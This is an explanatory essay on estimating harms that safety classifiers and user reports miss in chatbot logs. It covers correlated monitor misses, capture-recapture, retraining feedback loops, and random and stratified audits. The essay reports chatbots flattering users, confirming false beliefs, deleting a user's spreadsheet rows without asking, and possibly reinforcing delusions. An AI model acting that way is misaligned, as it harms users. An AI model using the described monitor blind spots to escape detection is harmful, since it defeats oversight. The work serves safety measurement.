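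Clio is weakest on rare harm, because it finds patterns across many conversations, and a single extreme case doesn't form one. It can also miss common harm that is spread thinly. Suppose the developer sorts the invented week into 1,000 groups of 1,000 conversations, scoring each harmless conversation 1 and each harmful one 5. If the 950 missed cases of subtle harm are spread evenly, each group contains about one, which raises its average score by 0.004, too little for anyone to notice. If 200 of them fall into one group, its average rises by 0.8. Whether the cases cluster like this depends on how the developer groups conversations. Excessive agreement can turn up in conversations about marriage, business or religion, so grouping by topic may scatter it, while grouping by the chatbot's behavior would bring it together.

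The comparison also depends on the concern score being correct. If Claude and the classifiers both rate a kind of conversation as harmless, the group gets a low concern score and few flags, so it looks fine. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't prove that a harm is absent.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio a year later, on conversations from December 2025, this time knowing what they were looking for. They grouped conversations by descriptions of what Claude and the user had done. Their method also shows how easily selection can return. To save money, they first used a small model to discard conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger model graded only the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, which is good recall for a first filter, but the remaining tenth or so never reached the stronger model.

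### Looking for worsening mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had model judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The judges assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, rated the severity from 0 to 7, and supported their verdict with quotations. Models then grouped the problems by theme.

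In one case, a user wanted a macro (a small program) to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, but hadn't made clear whether to delete certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows, without asking first or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, lost all their data and came back annoyed. A classifier reading only the answer would have had little reason to flag it, because the code looked fine.

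Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, so mood is a useful clue but a poor flagger by itself. If the same ratio held for harm in the invented week, a reviewer would have to open about 250 such conversations to find a harmful one, compared with 500 chosen at random and fewer than three from the review queue. Most of the filtering therefore has to happen in the judge's second step. Sheahan found that newer models were better at this step, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1. But the test set contained a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic does, so the same judge would have lower precision on real traffic.

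The method has little evidence to use when users are satisfied. These include the people who gave Claude a thumbs up for confirming their false beliefs, and anyone who believes a bad answer and leaves. A user who is wrongly told that reheating makes old rice safe may say thank you and close the window, and the chat won't show whether they got sick. The judges also can't read everyone's chats, because OpenAI used only those of users whose settings allow it to improve its models with their data.

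Sheahan calls one of the finds a fortunate catch. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because the message sounded distressed, and it attributed that distress to the user. It might have missed a scam message written in a calmer tone.

A concern score doesn't depend on the user's mood, so Clio's comparison can find harms in conversations where the user was happy. The search by mood can find a single bad conversation that a group average would hide. It makes sense to run both, but both rely on a language model's judgement, so they may both miss harms that the model fails to recognise.

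### Whether flaggers cover for each other

Adding user reports or a second classifier to a first classifier works well only if the flaggers miss different conversations. Karne checked all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, and 15 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were unrelated. Letting either monitor in a pair raise a flag caught more but also produced more false alarms. When Karne held false alarms to the level of a single monitor, no pair used this way did better than the best monitor alone.

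Correlated misses also make *capture-recapture* an unreliable shortcut for counting missed harm. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, they infer that the first catch was about half of all the fish. A developer can treat the harmful conversations caught by two flaggers as the two catches, using only the labels from the queue.

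Suppose that a classifier and user reports raised all the flags in the invented week, and that the harmful conversations divide up as follows.

| | Overt harm | Subtle harm | All harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flagged it | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Only the classifier | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Only a user | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Neither | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The developer knows the first three rows of the last column and wants the fourth. Users reported 210 harmful conversations, and the classifier caught 175 of them, or 83%. If it caught 83% of all harmful conversations, its 915 catches would imply a total of 1,098. Subtracting the 950 already in the queue leaves 148 missed harms. The same calculation in one step is

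$$\text{missed} = \frac{\text{only classifier} \times \text{only user}}{\text{both}} = \frac{740 \times 35}{175} = 148.$$

The true number is 1,050. The developer would also put recall at about 87%, when it is 47.5%.

Users mostly report overt harm, which the classifier is also good at catching, so the harms they report aren't typical of all harms. Among the harmful conversations that users did not report, the classifier catches only 740 out of 1,790, or 41%. Within each kind of harm, though, user reports and classifier flags are independent. The classifier catches 87.5% of overt harm whether or not a user reports it. The two are correlated overall only because one kind of harm is easy for both users and the classifier to catch and another is hard for both.

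The same problem arises when researchers estimate the number of cancer cases from death certificates and hospital records, because both are more likely to include severe cases (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020, *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*). *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that lists in public health and demography often overlap too much for similar reasons, which makes estimates of the total too low.

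Estimating each kind of harm separately works here for overt harm, which the flaggers already catch well, but not for subtle harm. For overt harm, the estimate of missed cases is 700 × 25 / 175, which is exactly the 100 that both flaggers missed. For subtle harm it is 40 × 10 / 0, which is undefined because no case was on both lists. If one of the 50 flagged cases had been on both lists, with 39 from the classifier alone and 10 from users alone, the estimate would have been 390, still far below the actual 950. A kind of harm that neither flagger ever flags adds nothing to either list, so no calculation from the lists can include it.

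Sun and colleagues propose multiplying the simple estimate by an *odds ratio*, which measures how strongly appearing on one list is associated with appearing on the other. A value of 1 means no association, and a value above 1 means that the lists tend to contain the same cases. In the invented week the odds ratio is about 7.1, which raises the estimate from 148 to 1,050. The developer can't calculate the odds ratio without knowing the number of missed harms, but may be willing to assume that it lies between 1 and 10. The number of missed harms would then be between 148 and 1,480. This range doesn't account for chance. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) applies a similar check to a count of casualties, and the estimates rise as the assumed association gets stronger.

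So if the developer is confident that the flaggers tend to catch the same things, 148 is useful as a lower bound. But when a classifier blocks a bad answer during the chat, the user never sees it and can't report it. This makes the overlap artificially small, so the simple estimate may be too high.

### A procedure for comparing groups

The following steps produce a list of places to look for harms the flaggers missed. Estimating the total amount of missed harm requires a random audit instead.

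1. **Calculate flag rates from the whole log.** Break them down by language, topic and conversation length, and count classifier flags, user reports and reviewer flags separately. A language with many classifier flags but no user reports may simply lack a translated report button. Small groups are unreliable: at the invented week's average rate of 0.25%, a group of 1,000 conversations has about an 8% chance of containing no flags at all.

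2. **Score a random sample for concern.** Include flagged and unflagged conversations, and give the model judge the whole conversation. Its instructions should ask what the chatbot's responses did, because a shocking request with a good answer needs no correction. In each group, record the share of high scores as well as the average.

3. **List the groups with high concern and few flags.** A low flag rate means little by itself. Sharma and colleagues found a potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, so equal flag rates for the two would be suspicious. Suppose that in the invented week conversations of more than 30 turns have the average flag rate, but the judge gives 1.5% of them a high score, compared with 0.3% of all conversations. They belong on the list even though their flag rate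 looks normal.

4. **Have reviewers read some unflagged conversations from every group on the list.** They may find that the judge was wrong, that the chatbot refused, or that the flaggers really did miss something. Ask them to note harms that fit no category.

5. **Repeat the comparison after every change to the chatbot, the classifiers or the policy.** Retraining can change what the flaggers miss, so an old list may point to the wrong groups.

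## How repeated retraining narrows what gets flagged

A classifier that misses most subtle harm produces a set of labels that underrepresents it. If the developer trains the next classifier on those labels, the imbalance carries over into the next round of flags and can grow. Retraining the chatbot creates a second feedback loop. The chatbot learns from corrected responses to stop producing the harms that flaggers catch, but it may keep producing the ones they miss.

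### From flags to labels and back

Social media companies openly describe the first loop as a strength. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, a model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The technology then learns from each reviewer's decision. In *How technology helps prioritize review*, Meta calls this a "human-technology feedback loop" and considers it vital to keeping the systems current. But reviewers can label only the posts that reach them, a problem that *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) calls selective sampling.

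Suppose the developer in the invented week started out with 2,500 reviews a week, split equally between conversations that looked overtly harmful and conversations that looked subtly harmful. The two kinds of harm are equally common, but subtle harm is harder to pick out, so a review finds 0.4 harmful conversations on average in the overt group and 0.2 in the subtle group. After each round, the developer retrains the classifier on the finds, and each kind of harm gets the same share of the next round's reviews as it had of the last round's finds. If $s_t$ is the overt share of reviews in round $t$, then

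$$s_{t+1} = \frac{0.4\,s_t}{0.4\,s_t + 0.2\,(1-s_t)}.$$

| Round | Overt share of reviews | Overt finds | Subtle finds | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 667 | 167 | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 800 | 100 | 36% |
| 4 | 89% | 889 | 56 | 38% |
| 5 | 94% | 941 | 29 | 39% |

The ratio of overt to subtle reviews doubles every round. By round 13, subtle harm would get less than one of the 2,500 reviews. Traffic hasn't changed, and the figures a manager would see keep improving, with precision up from 30% to 39% and total finds up from 750 to 971. Round 4 nearly matches the invented week's queue, which had 900 overt harms, 50 subtle ones and a precision of 38%. A team could therefore end up with that queue even if it gave both kinds of harm equal attention at the start.

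The fixed find rates are a simplification. Overt cases would become harder to find as reviewers worked through the 1,000 cases that exist each week, which would slow the loop. But a classifier trained on fewer subtle examples each round may also get worse at detecting them, which would speed the loop up.

### Police patrols and crime records

Researchers first worked out this kind of loop in detail for predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

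Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing software. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result shows a one-time bias, copied from the records into the forecasts. To study the feedback loop, they simulated a year of patrols, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

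The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts. The loop does depend on officers finding more crime where they patrol more, and the study assumed the 20% figure. The study shows what the algorithm would do under that assumption but doesn't measure a loop in a working police department.

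Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simpler model to prove when patrols converge on one district. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

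If the crime rates are 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second district. If the rates are equal, the split of patrols between the districts settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. An officer who chose a district at random each day would eventually learn the true rates.

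Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Oakland data. The region with the most police records had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen one had 7. Estimated drug use in the two regions was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Splitting patrols in proportion to drug use would send 61% of them to the first region, but the urn model sent all of them there.

Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers spend 90% of their days in district A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Let $p$ be the share of patrols in A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the crime rates. The chances that a day adds a ball for A and for B are then

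$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears in both, so the balls accumulate in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ no matter where the patrols went. Weighting each discovery by one over the patrol rate has the same effect, and this inverse-probability weighting can also correct a queue of flagged conversations. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

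A chatbot developer can make the same correction by dividing the number of cases found of each kind of harm by the number of reviews spent on it. In round 1, the rates are 500 / 1,250 = 0.4 for overt harm and 250 / 1,250 = 0.2 for subtle harm, so overt harm gets 67% of the next round's reviews. The rates are the same in round 2, so the share stays at 67%.

That stops the runaway feedback, but 67% is still higher than the overt share of all harm, which is 50%. Dividing by the number of reviews corrects for how often reviewers looked, but not for how hard each kind of harm is to find. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and warn that their solution might not work otherwise.

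### The chatbot stops producing what gets flagged

In the second loop, which has no close counterpart in policing, each corrected response makes the chatbot less likely to repeat a harm that a flagger caught. If training reduces those harms more than the missed ones, the missed ones become a larger share of the harms that remain, even if the flaggers never change.

Suppose that training removes a fraction $a$ of the harms that flaggers would catch and a fraction $b$ of those they would miss. If recall was $R$ before training, afterwards it is

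$$R' = \frac{R\,(1-a)}{R\,(1-a) + (1-R)\,(1-b)}.$$

Recall falls whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. In the invented week, if training removed 80% of the caught kind and none of the missed kind, the 950 caught harms would fall to 190 and the 1,050 missed harms would remain. Recall would drop from 47.5% to about 15%, and to 3.5% after a second such round. The first round would still make the chatbot safer, because total harm would fall by 38%. But the queue would show a fall of 80%, so falling flag counts are weak evidence of success.

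The first loop raised precision from 30% to 39%. The second would lower it to about 11% if the number of false alarms in the queue stayed at 1,550, because there would be fewer harmful conversations left to catch. In a pipeline with both loops, these opposing effects could keep precision steady while recall fell sharply. A developer might also react to falling precision by raising the classifier's threshold, which would probably remove some of the few flags that catch subtle harm.

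For some missed harms, $b$ could even be negative, meaning that training makes them more common. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its social chat characters. Safety classifiers filter user conversations before Meta draws training prompts from them. For one dataset, Meta then generates several new responses to each prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, based mainly on how engaging it is. A conversation in which a user is losing touch with reality could pass the filter if no single message looks dangerous, and the most engaging response might encourage the user's delusions. Meta also trains on separate safety data, which may prevent this, but the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

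### What companies and researchers have documented

Chatbot developers have documented parts of the first loop. Anthropic, for example, says it trains its Safeguards team's models on flagged conversations. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic lets users opt out of model training, except for conversations that are flagged for safety review or reported by users. Only those conversations are therefore available for training from people who opt out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 helped label training data for OpenAI's moderation classifiers, with people overseeing quality. If a model fails to recognise a harm both when it answers users and when it labels examples, the classifier may learn to miss that harm too.

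No published study appears to have followed either loop through successive versions of a chatbot. The safety monitors that Karne tested were better at catching requests the chatbot refuses than ones it answers, which is the pattern the second loop would produce. But even without a loop, explicit wording could make a request easier for the chatbot to refuse and for the monitor to flag.

Evidence from social media has a similar limit. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the default moderation on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They judged 83.7% of a sample of labelled posts to be harmful. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had labelled only 6 of the 27 they found harmful, a recall of 22%. With so few cases, the true recall could be roughly 9% to 42%.

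All six had labels that software usually applies. The service had caught none of the 17 harms in categories that rely more on people, such as threats and intolerance. In those categories, moderators usually see only what someone has reported or a system has surfaced. The first loop would produce high precision with low recall, but fixed rules can too. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that Bluesky's image software had missed. Of these, 22 had scored just below a threshold, and 14 had high scores only in categories that no rule used. Their audit shows a gap at one point in time, but doesn't show that retraining caused it.

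Facebook's history shows how a company can weaken one of the checks on the loop. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that the company's proactive detection rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. This rate is the share of removed content that Facebook's systems found before anyone reported it. Rosen, then the company's head of integrity, acknowledges that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". In the invented week, the classifier caught 915 of the 950 harms in the queue. If its flags always came before user reports, its proactive rate would be 96%, even though overall recall was 47.5%. Removing the report button would raise the rate to 100% and cause 35 more harms to be missed.

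Facebook had done something similar, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on leaked documents, carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful than it was. In March 2021, employees estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 3 to 5% of hate-speech views. Rosen objects that removal is only one of Facebook's tools, and that prevalence had fallen to 0.05% of views. Both figures can be true, because hate speech can be rare on a platform even if most of it is never removed.

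### When the loop doesn't run away

Outside reports slow the loop because they don't depend on where reviewers are already looking. In the invented week, users report 200 overt harms and only 10 subtle ones. If the developer adds these reports each week to the raw finds before dividing up the next round's reviews, the overt share climbs to 99%, whereas without reports it climbs towards 100%. If users instead reported 200 of each, the share would settle at 74%. Ensign and colleagues likewise found that residents' reports weakened the loop without removing it, even though they assumed the reports matched the true crime rates.

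User reports also have to stay independent of the classifier. Facebook's automated tools classify some user reports as low-risk, and no human reviews them, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). If a chatbot developer used the same classifier to flag conversations and to rank user reports, the classifier could miss a harm and then rank the complaint about it too low to be reviewed.

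Spillover, where learning about one kind of harm helps the classifier find another, also limits how much repeated retraining narrows what gets flagged. If every ten finds of either kind led to one extra find of the other, the overt share would settle at 84%. With one extra find for every four, it would settle at 69%. Spillover is more plausible between similar harms, such as two kinds of scam, than between a scam and a conversation that gradually reinforces a delusion.

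Random review restores overlap because it can reach kinds of harm that no flagger has caught. At a prevalence of 0.2%, however, a reviewer who reads 250 random conversations a week will find a harmful one only about every second week, and without weighting it would have little effect on retraining alongside the hundreds from the queue. Weighted by the inverse of its 1-in-4,000 chance of being drawn, it would count as 4,000 conversations, but an estimate based on one or two such finds is very uncertain.

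### Signs of the loop in a live pipeline

A developer can watch for three signs, each of which can also have a harmless cause.

- Precision rises while outside complaints don't fall. A better classifier also raises precision, but if it were catching more of the harm that affects users, complaints per million conversations should eventually go down. Count complaints before any software sorts them, and note any change to the reporting button. Nie and colleagues had a similar warning with version 12 of Meta's chat model. The reward model preferred its responses 70.7% of the time on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two scores as a sign of overfitting.

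- The range of categories among confirmed harms shrinks. One way to track this is to square each category's share of the finds, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result is the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. In the numerical loop it falls from 1.8 in round 1 to about 1.06 in round 5. A category may also shrink because the chatbot has improved, so a reviewer should read some unflagged conversations of that kind before anyone declares the problem solved.

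- New categories arrive only through the press, lawsuits or outside researchers. Whenever the policy gains a category, record who noticed the harm first and whether older conversations in the log contain it. If they do, check whether any flagger caught them at the time. One surprise from outside may be bad luck, but if several in a row turn out to have been in the log for months, the pipeline has probably stopped finding new kinds of harm by itself.

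## Drawing a random audit of unflagged conversations

A *random audit* is a review of conversations drawn by chance, whether or not anyone flagged them. Unlike the review queue, it can measure the harm rate among unflagged conversations. The developer draws from a *sampling frame*, the set of conversations available to the audit, and each conversation has an *inclusion probability*, the known chance that it gets drawn. If reviewers read 3,000 of the invented week's 997,500 unflagged conversations, and each is equally likely to be drawn, the inclusion probability is about 0.3%.

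The developer chooses the audit's sampling probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them from the log, and a user's mood or account history can't influence them. Every conversation in the sampling frame has some chance of getting a label, so overlap holds by design there, but it fails completely for conversations outside the frame because the audit can't select them.

### What falls outside the frame

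A lot of traffic is usually unavailable for an audit. OpenAI, for example, doesn't use conversations from its API or its business, education and healthcare workspaces to improve its models unless the organisation agrees. It also excludes temporary chats and new conversations from users who have opted out. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for copies it has already separated from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons.

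*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the sampling frame OpenAI used for a study of how models misbehave in ordinary use. The frame covered ChatGPT users who allow their data to improve models, but left out temporary chats, employees' chats, and Enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic. For technical reasons it also left out every conversation with a file attached, so the study could not have found a harmful answer about an uploaded medical report. Williams and colleagues state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

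They randomly sampled user messages rather than conversations, so a conversation with 50 user messages was 50 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. This works for estimating how often individual responses go wrong. To estimate the share of *conversations* that are harmful, a developer should sample conversations or weight each one by the inverse of its number of user messages.

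Some exclusions depend on whether a conversation was flagged. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user has turned off model training, the company may still use their flagged conversations for safety work, but their unflagged ones stay out of future training. OpenAI makes an exception to its opt-out for conversations that users have rated. Its staff may also open conversations to investigate abuse, but they may read them to improve a model only if the user hasn't opted out. A random audit of opted-out users would be hard to justify as an abuse investigation, because it doesn't start from any suspicion of abuse.

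Rules like these build selective labels into the sampling frame, because for users who opted out, the developer can learn only from the conversations that the flaggers caught.

Retention rules can also remove unflagged conversations from the log sooner than flagged ones. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*, which covers organisations' accounts, Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it, but keeps flagged conversations for up to two years. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm and searches last year's log for it may therefore find the flagged cases but few of the unflagged ones. Drawing each week's audit sample when the week ends is safer, though users may already have deleted conversations they regret.

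A gap in the sampling frame biases the estimate if the conversations left out have a different harm rate from those included. Suppose that 20% of the invented week's unflagged conversations come from users who opted out, so the frame excludes them. Suppose also that these conversations contain 450 of the 1,050 missed harms, perhaps because people who discuss sensitive matters are more careful with their settings. The frame then holds 600 missed harms in 798,000 conversations, and applying that rate to all 997,500 gives an estimate of 750. Reading more conversations from the same frame would make the developer more confident in that estimate without correcting the bias.

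The sampling frame can also shift without any change in the product. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Claude's consumer privacy policy changed in September 2025 from using chats for training only if users had opted in to using them unless users opted out. An audit limited to chats available for training would have drawn from a different group of users after that date, so its harm rate might have jumped even if Claude had not changed.

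A developer should at least publish the sampling frame with the estimate. If classifiers run on all traffic, the developer should also compare flag rates inside and outside the frame. If opted-out users' conversations are flagged twice as often as others, their rate of missed harm probably differs too, though one can't tell from the flag rates by how much. The calculations below assume that the frame includes all 997,500 unflagged conversations.

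### Users' privacy

Of 3,000 unflagged conversations, about 2,997 contain nothing wrong, so reviewers in a random audit will mostly read harmless conversations. Some of these users will have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. In the hypothetical service, a person who has one unflagged conversation a day could expect a stranger to read about one of them a year.

Reading unflagged conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and a developer shouldn't dismiss that because the purpose is safety. But the chance that any one conversation is read shrinks as the service grows, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many conversations reviewers read and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. A service with 100 million unflagged conversations a week would learn as much about its harm rate from reading 3,000 of them as a smaller service would, and each conversation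 would have a 1 in 33,000 chance of being read. Since nothing else can supply the harm rate among unflagged conversations, a small audit with tight access seems easier to defend than having no idea how much harm goes unflagged.

De-identifying conversations makes the audit less intrusive. Anthropic automatically separates chats from the user's ID before using them to improve Claude, and filters or obscures sensitive data. Williams and colleagues' pipeline removed account identifiers and identifying information before any analysis, and they published only aggregate rates. Neither approach guarantees anonymity, because details such as a user's illness, employer and small town can together identify them without a name.

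De-identification can also hide harm. In the earlier example of the fasting plan, the flaggers missed four users who had disclosed an eating disorder in a previous conversation. A reviewer who sees only the de-identified text would pass all four, because their conversations match the harmless ones. One compromise is to attach a short marker, such as "earlier disclosure of an eating disorder", and leave out the rest of the history.

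The developer can go further and let only models read the conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, employees have no access to the raw conversations, and Clio reports a pattern only if enough users share it. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that a separate version for safety work can link results back to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff can view those results. Machine-only reading protects users best, but nobody checks the model's judgments. In practice, the developer can have a model judge read every conversation in the frame and have people read a small sample.

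### How many conversations to read

A simple random audit of 3,000 unflagged conversations would find 3.2 missed harms on average. Each sampled conversation represents 332.5 unflagged ones (997,500 divided by 3,000), so finding three missed harms would give an estimate of about 1,000, close to the true 1,050.

In about nine weeks out of ten, the audit would find between one and six harms, so its estimate of missed harms would range from 330 to 2,000. A developer who finds exactly three should still report a 95% confidence interval of about 210 to 2,900. With 950 harms caught, recall could then be anywhere from 25% to 82%, which is a wide range but narrower than the 0.1% to 100% that the queue alone allowed.

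In about 4% of weeks the audit would find nothing. The temptation is to conclude that the flaggers miss nothing, and the *rule of three* shows how far that is from the truth. If a share $\lambda$ of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that $n$ random ones include no harmful conversation is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3, so after $n$ reviews with no finds, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below $3/n$. For 3,000 reviews, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed harms a week, and the developer can claim only that recall is at least 49%. In the invented week, that claim would be slightly wrong because 1,050 harms went unflagged. Limits set with 95% confidence are occasionally wrong in this way. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 100 harms a week go unflagged, reviewers would have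 to read about 30,000 conversations and find no harms.

A precise estimate requires far more labels than that. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculated how many random items people must label to have a 95% probability of getting within 20% of the true rate. That takes about 9,500 items if the rate is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%, which is roughly the rate in the invented week. Getting within 10% would take four times as many.

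Thirteen weekly audits combined would find about 41 harms, enough to estimate the harm rate to within roughly 30%. But that estimate is an average over the quarter, and the developer may have retrained the chatbot twice in that time.

### Reading more where a model judge is suspicious

A model judge can help the audit find more harms per review without deciding its outcome. Suppose the judge scores every unflagged conversation in the invented week. The highest-scoring 1% (9,975 conversations) contains 630 of the missed harms, and the other 987,525 conversations contain 420. For the 3,000 reviews, the developer draws 1,500 conversations at random from each group. Statisticians call the groups *strata* and the method *stratified sampling*.

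Reviewers would find about 95 harms in the top group and, on average, 0.64 in the rest. But a raw count would now exaggerate the harm rate enormously, because half of the reviews went to 1% of the conversations. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, published in 1952, corrects for this with the same inverse-probability weighting as before:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

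Here $y_i$ is 1 if reviewers label conversation $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability, and $\hat{M}$ is the estimated number of missed harms. In the top group, $\pi_i$ is 1,500 / 9,975, so each harmful conversation reviewers find counts as 6.65 missed harms. In the rest, $\pi_i$ is 1,500 / 987,525, so each one counts as about 658.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. People decide which sampled conversations are harmful, and the judge affects only how likely each conversation is to be sampled. An unflagged harmful conversation with inclusion probability $\pi$ enters the sum with probability $\pi$ and then counts as $1/\pi$, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. A useless judge would place harmful conversations in the top group no more often than chance, so the audit would find fewer of them, but this would not bias the estimate.

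The noise comes from the second group. In 53% of weeks, reviewers would find no harms there, and the estimated total would be about 630. In 34% they would find one, which would raise the estimate to about 1,290. Finding two harms would raise it to 1,950. The estimates average 1,050 over many weeks, but hardly any single week's estimate is close to that.

The *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, shows how little the equal split improves the count.

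| Audit of 3,000 unflagged conversations | Expected finds | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 3.2 | 590 |
| 1,500 from the top 1%, 1,500 from the rest | 95 | 530 |
| 320 from the top 1%, 2,680 from the rest | 21 | 415 |

With the equal split, reviewers find 30 times as many harms as in a simple random sample, but the standard error falls by only about a tenth. Most of the finds refine a number that was never the main source of doubt. The third row uses the split that makes the standard error as small as possible. For a total of $n$ reviews, it gives group $h$

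$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\,\sigma_k},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of conversations in the group and $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ measures how much labels vary when a share $p_h$ is harmful. The large group gets most of the reviews because an error in its harm rate is multiplied by nearly a million conversations. A developer who mainly wants examples of missed harm should lean towards the top group, and one who mainly wants a count should lean towards the rest.

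If reviewers find no harmful conversations in the second group, standard software treats that group's harm rate as if it were known to be zero. It would report a total of 630 with a standard error of about 58, which can be badly misleading. By the rule of three, after 1,500 clean reviews, as much as 0.2% of the second group could still be harmful, which is nearly 2,000 conversations. The developer should report that upper limit alongside the estimate.

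The audit depends on reviewers labelling every conversation drawn. If they skip conversations in languages they can't read, or replace a dull conversation with a more interesting one, the recorded inclusion probabilities will be wrong. The developer should store each probability with the label, because the weights can't be reconstructed after the judge's scores change.

### Recall reporting under the Digital Services Act

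Wei and colleagues developed their version of this method for the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Accuracy in the literal sense, the share of decisions that are correct, would be almost useless to regulators. In the invented week, the flaggers classify 99.74% of conversations correctly but miss more than half of the harmful ones, and flagging nothing at all would be 99.8% accurate. Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be interpreted as requiring precision and recall, and that sampling can make recall practical enough to measure that regulators could require it.

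They first simulated an audit on about 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. A simple keyword filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, with an accuracy of nearly 95%. To estimate what the filter missed, they sorted the remaining comments by a classifier's score and divided them into equal-sized groups. They simulated human review by revealing the existing labels, starting with a small pilot sample from each group, and used the pilot results to decide how to split the rest of the reviews. The best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

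The team then tried the method on six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. In each community, they labelled 50 comments from each of eight groups. They calculated that stratified sampling would need 15 to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to get within 20% of the true rate, even though the classifier had been trained on a seventh community. Moderators' estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the team couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack, though r/legaladvice moderators also remove many comments for being off topic.

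The published margins of error look too small. For r/politics, the paper reports a rate of 7%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, from 400 labels. But even a wider margin of 1.4 points, or 20% of the rate, would take more than 1,000 labels by the paper's own calculation. The comparison between the two sampling methods doesn't depend on those margins.

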